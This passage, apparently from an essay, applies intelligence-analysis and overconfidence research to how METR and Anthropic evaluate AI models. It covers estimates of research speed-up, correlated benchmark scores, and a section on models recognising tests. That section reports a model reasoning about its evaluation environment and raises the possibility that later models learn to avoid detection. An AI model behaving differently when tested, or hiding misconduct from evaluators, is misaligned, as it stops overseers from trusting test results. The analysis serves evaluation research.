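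The estimate also relies on benchmark scores, so it assumes that faster growth in those scores means equally faster progress in research. Other evidence gives very different numbers. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's trial with experienced programmers showed that people can badly misjudge such effects. Even if the employees were right, their twelvefold gain evidently did not produce twelvefold progress for the company.

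More scores would narrow the estimate of how fast the models are improving, but they would not show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. That requires knowing how the causes fit together, the fourth of Heuer's types. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on this point. According to a German translation of the report's redaction notice in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This resembles what Heuer calls conceptually driven analysis, although METR had far more data than his analysts usually did.

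Anthropic could state in advance whether the threshold counts the total speed-up or only AI's share. A trial that randomly withheld AI from some research projects would provide better evidence of AI's effect, if enough researchers agreed to work without it. Until then, METR's and Anthropic's researchers could separately estimate the rate of progress without AI, then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, as in the IDEA protocol.

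### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it does, repeating the test will give a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests, which may not match its behaviour in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, but this alone does not show that the model would have acted differently elsewhere.

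Good behaviour in a test has little diagnosticity when two opposite explanations would both predict it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misconduct, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought the second possibility could justify more concern.

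Evaluators need evidence about which the two explanations make different predictions. Records of how a model behaves in everyday use and information about its training may help. METR argues that testing a model before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators should also write down in advance what they would conclude from a clean result, or they may interpret it to fit what they already believe.

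### Do more results make evaluators too confident?

More benchmark scores might make AI evaluators overconfident, as extra variables made Slovic's handicappers overconfident. This is an extrapolation, because there seems to be no published experiment that gave evaluators different numbers of test results and measured their confidence.

The public record gives some reason to doubt it. METR rejected all three of its own estimates for Sol, and its researcher David Rein warned that the measurements for recent models were "extremely noisy". But METR's staff specialise in measurement and publish their margins of error. People who see only the resulting chart may react differently. Witkin complains that the chart spread widely among researchers and executives because it made a popular story look rigorous.

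An evaluator who overlooks the correlation between tests could easily become overconfident. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds and sees ten results, each twice as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. If the results were independent, the odds would rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the ten results would count as only about 1.2 independent ones, and the odds would rise to about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%.

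Researchers could test evaluators for this mistake using older models whose scores are already known. They could randomly assign each evaluator to see 3, 10 or 30 benchmark scores for an unnamed model, then ask for the probability that it passed another test. Zhu's correlations suggest that accuracy would improve only slightly after the first few scores. If their confidence kept rising anyway, the evaluators would have the same problem as the handicappers.
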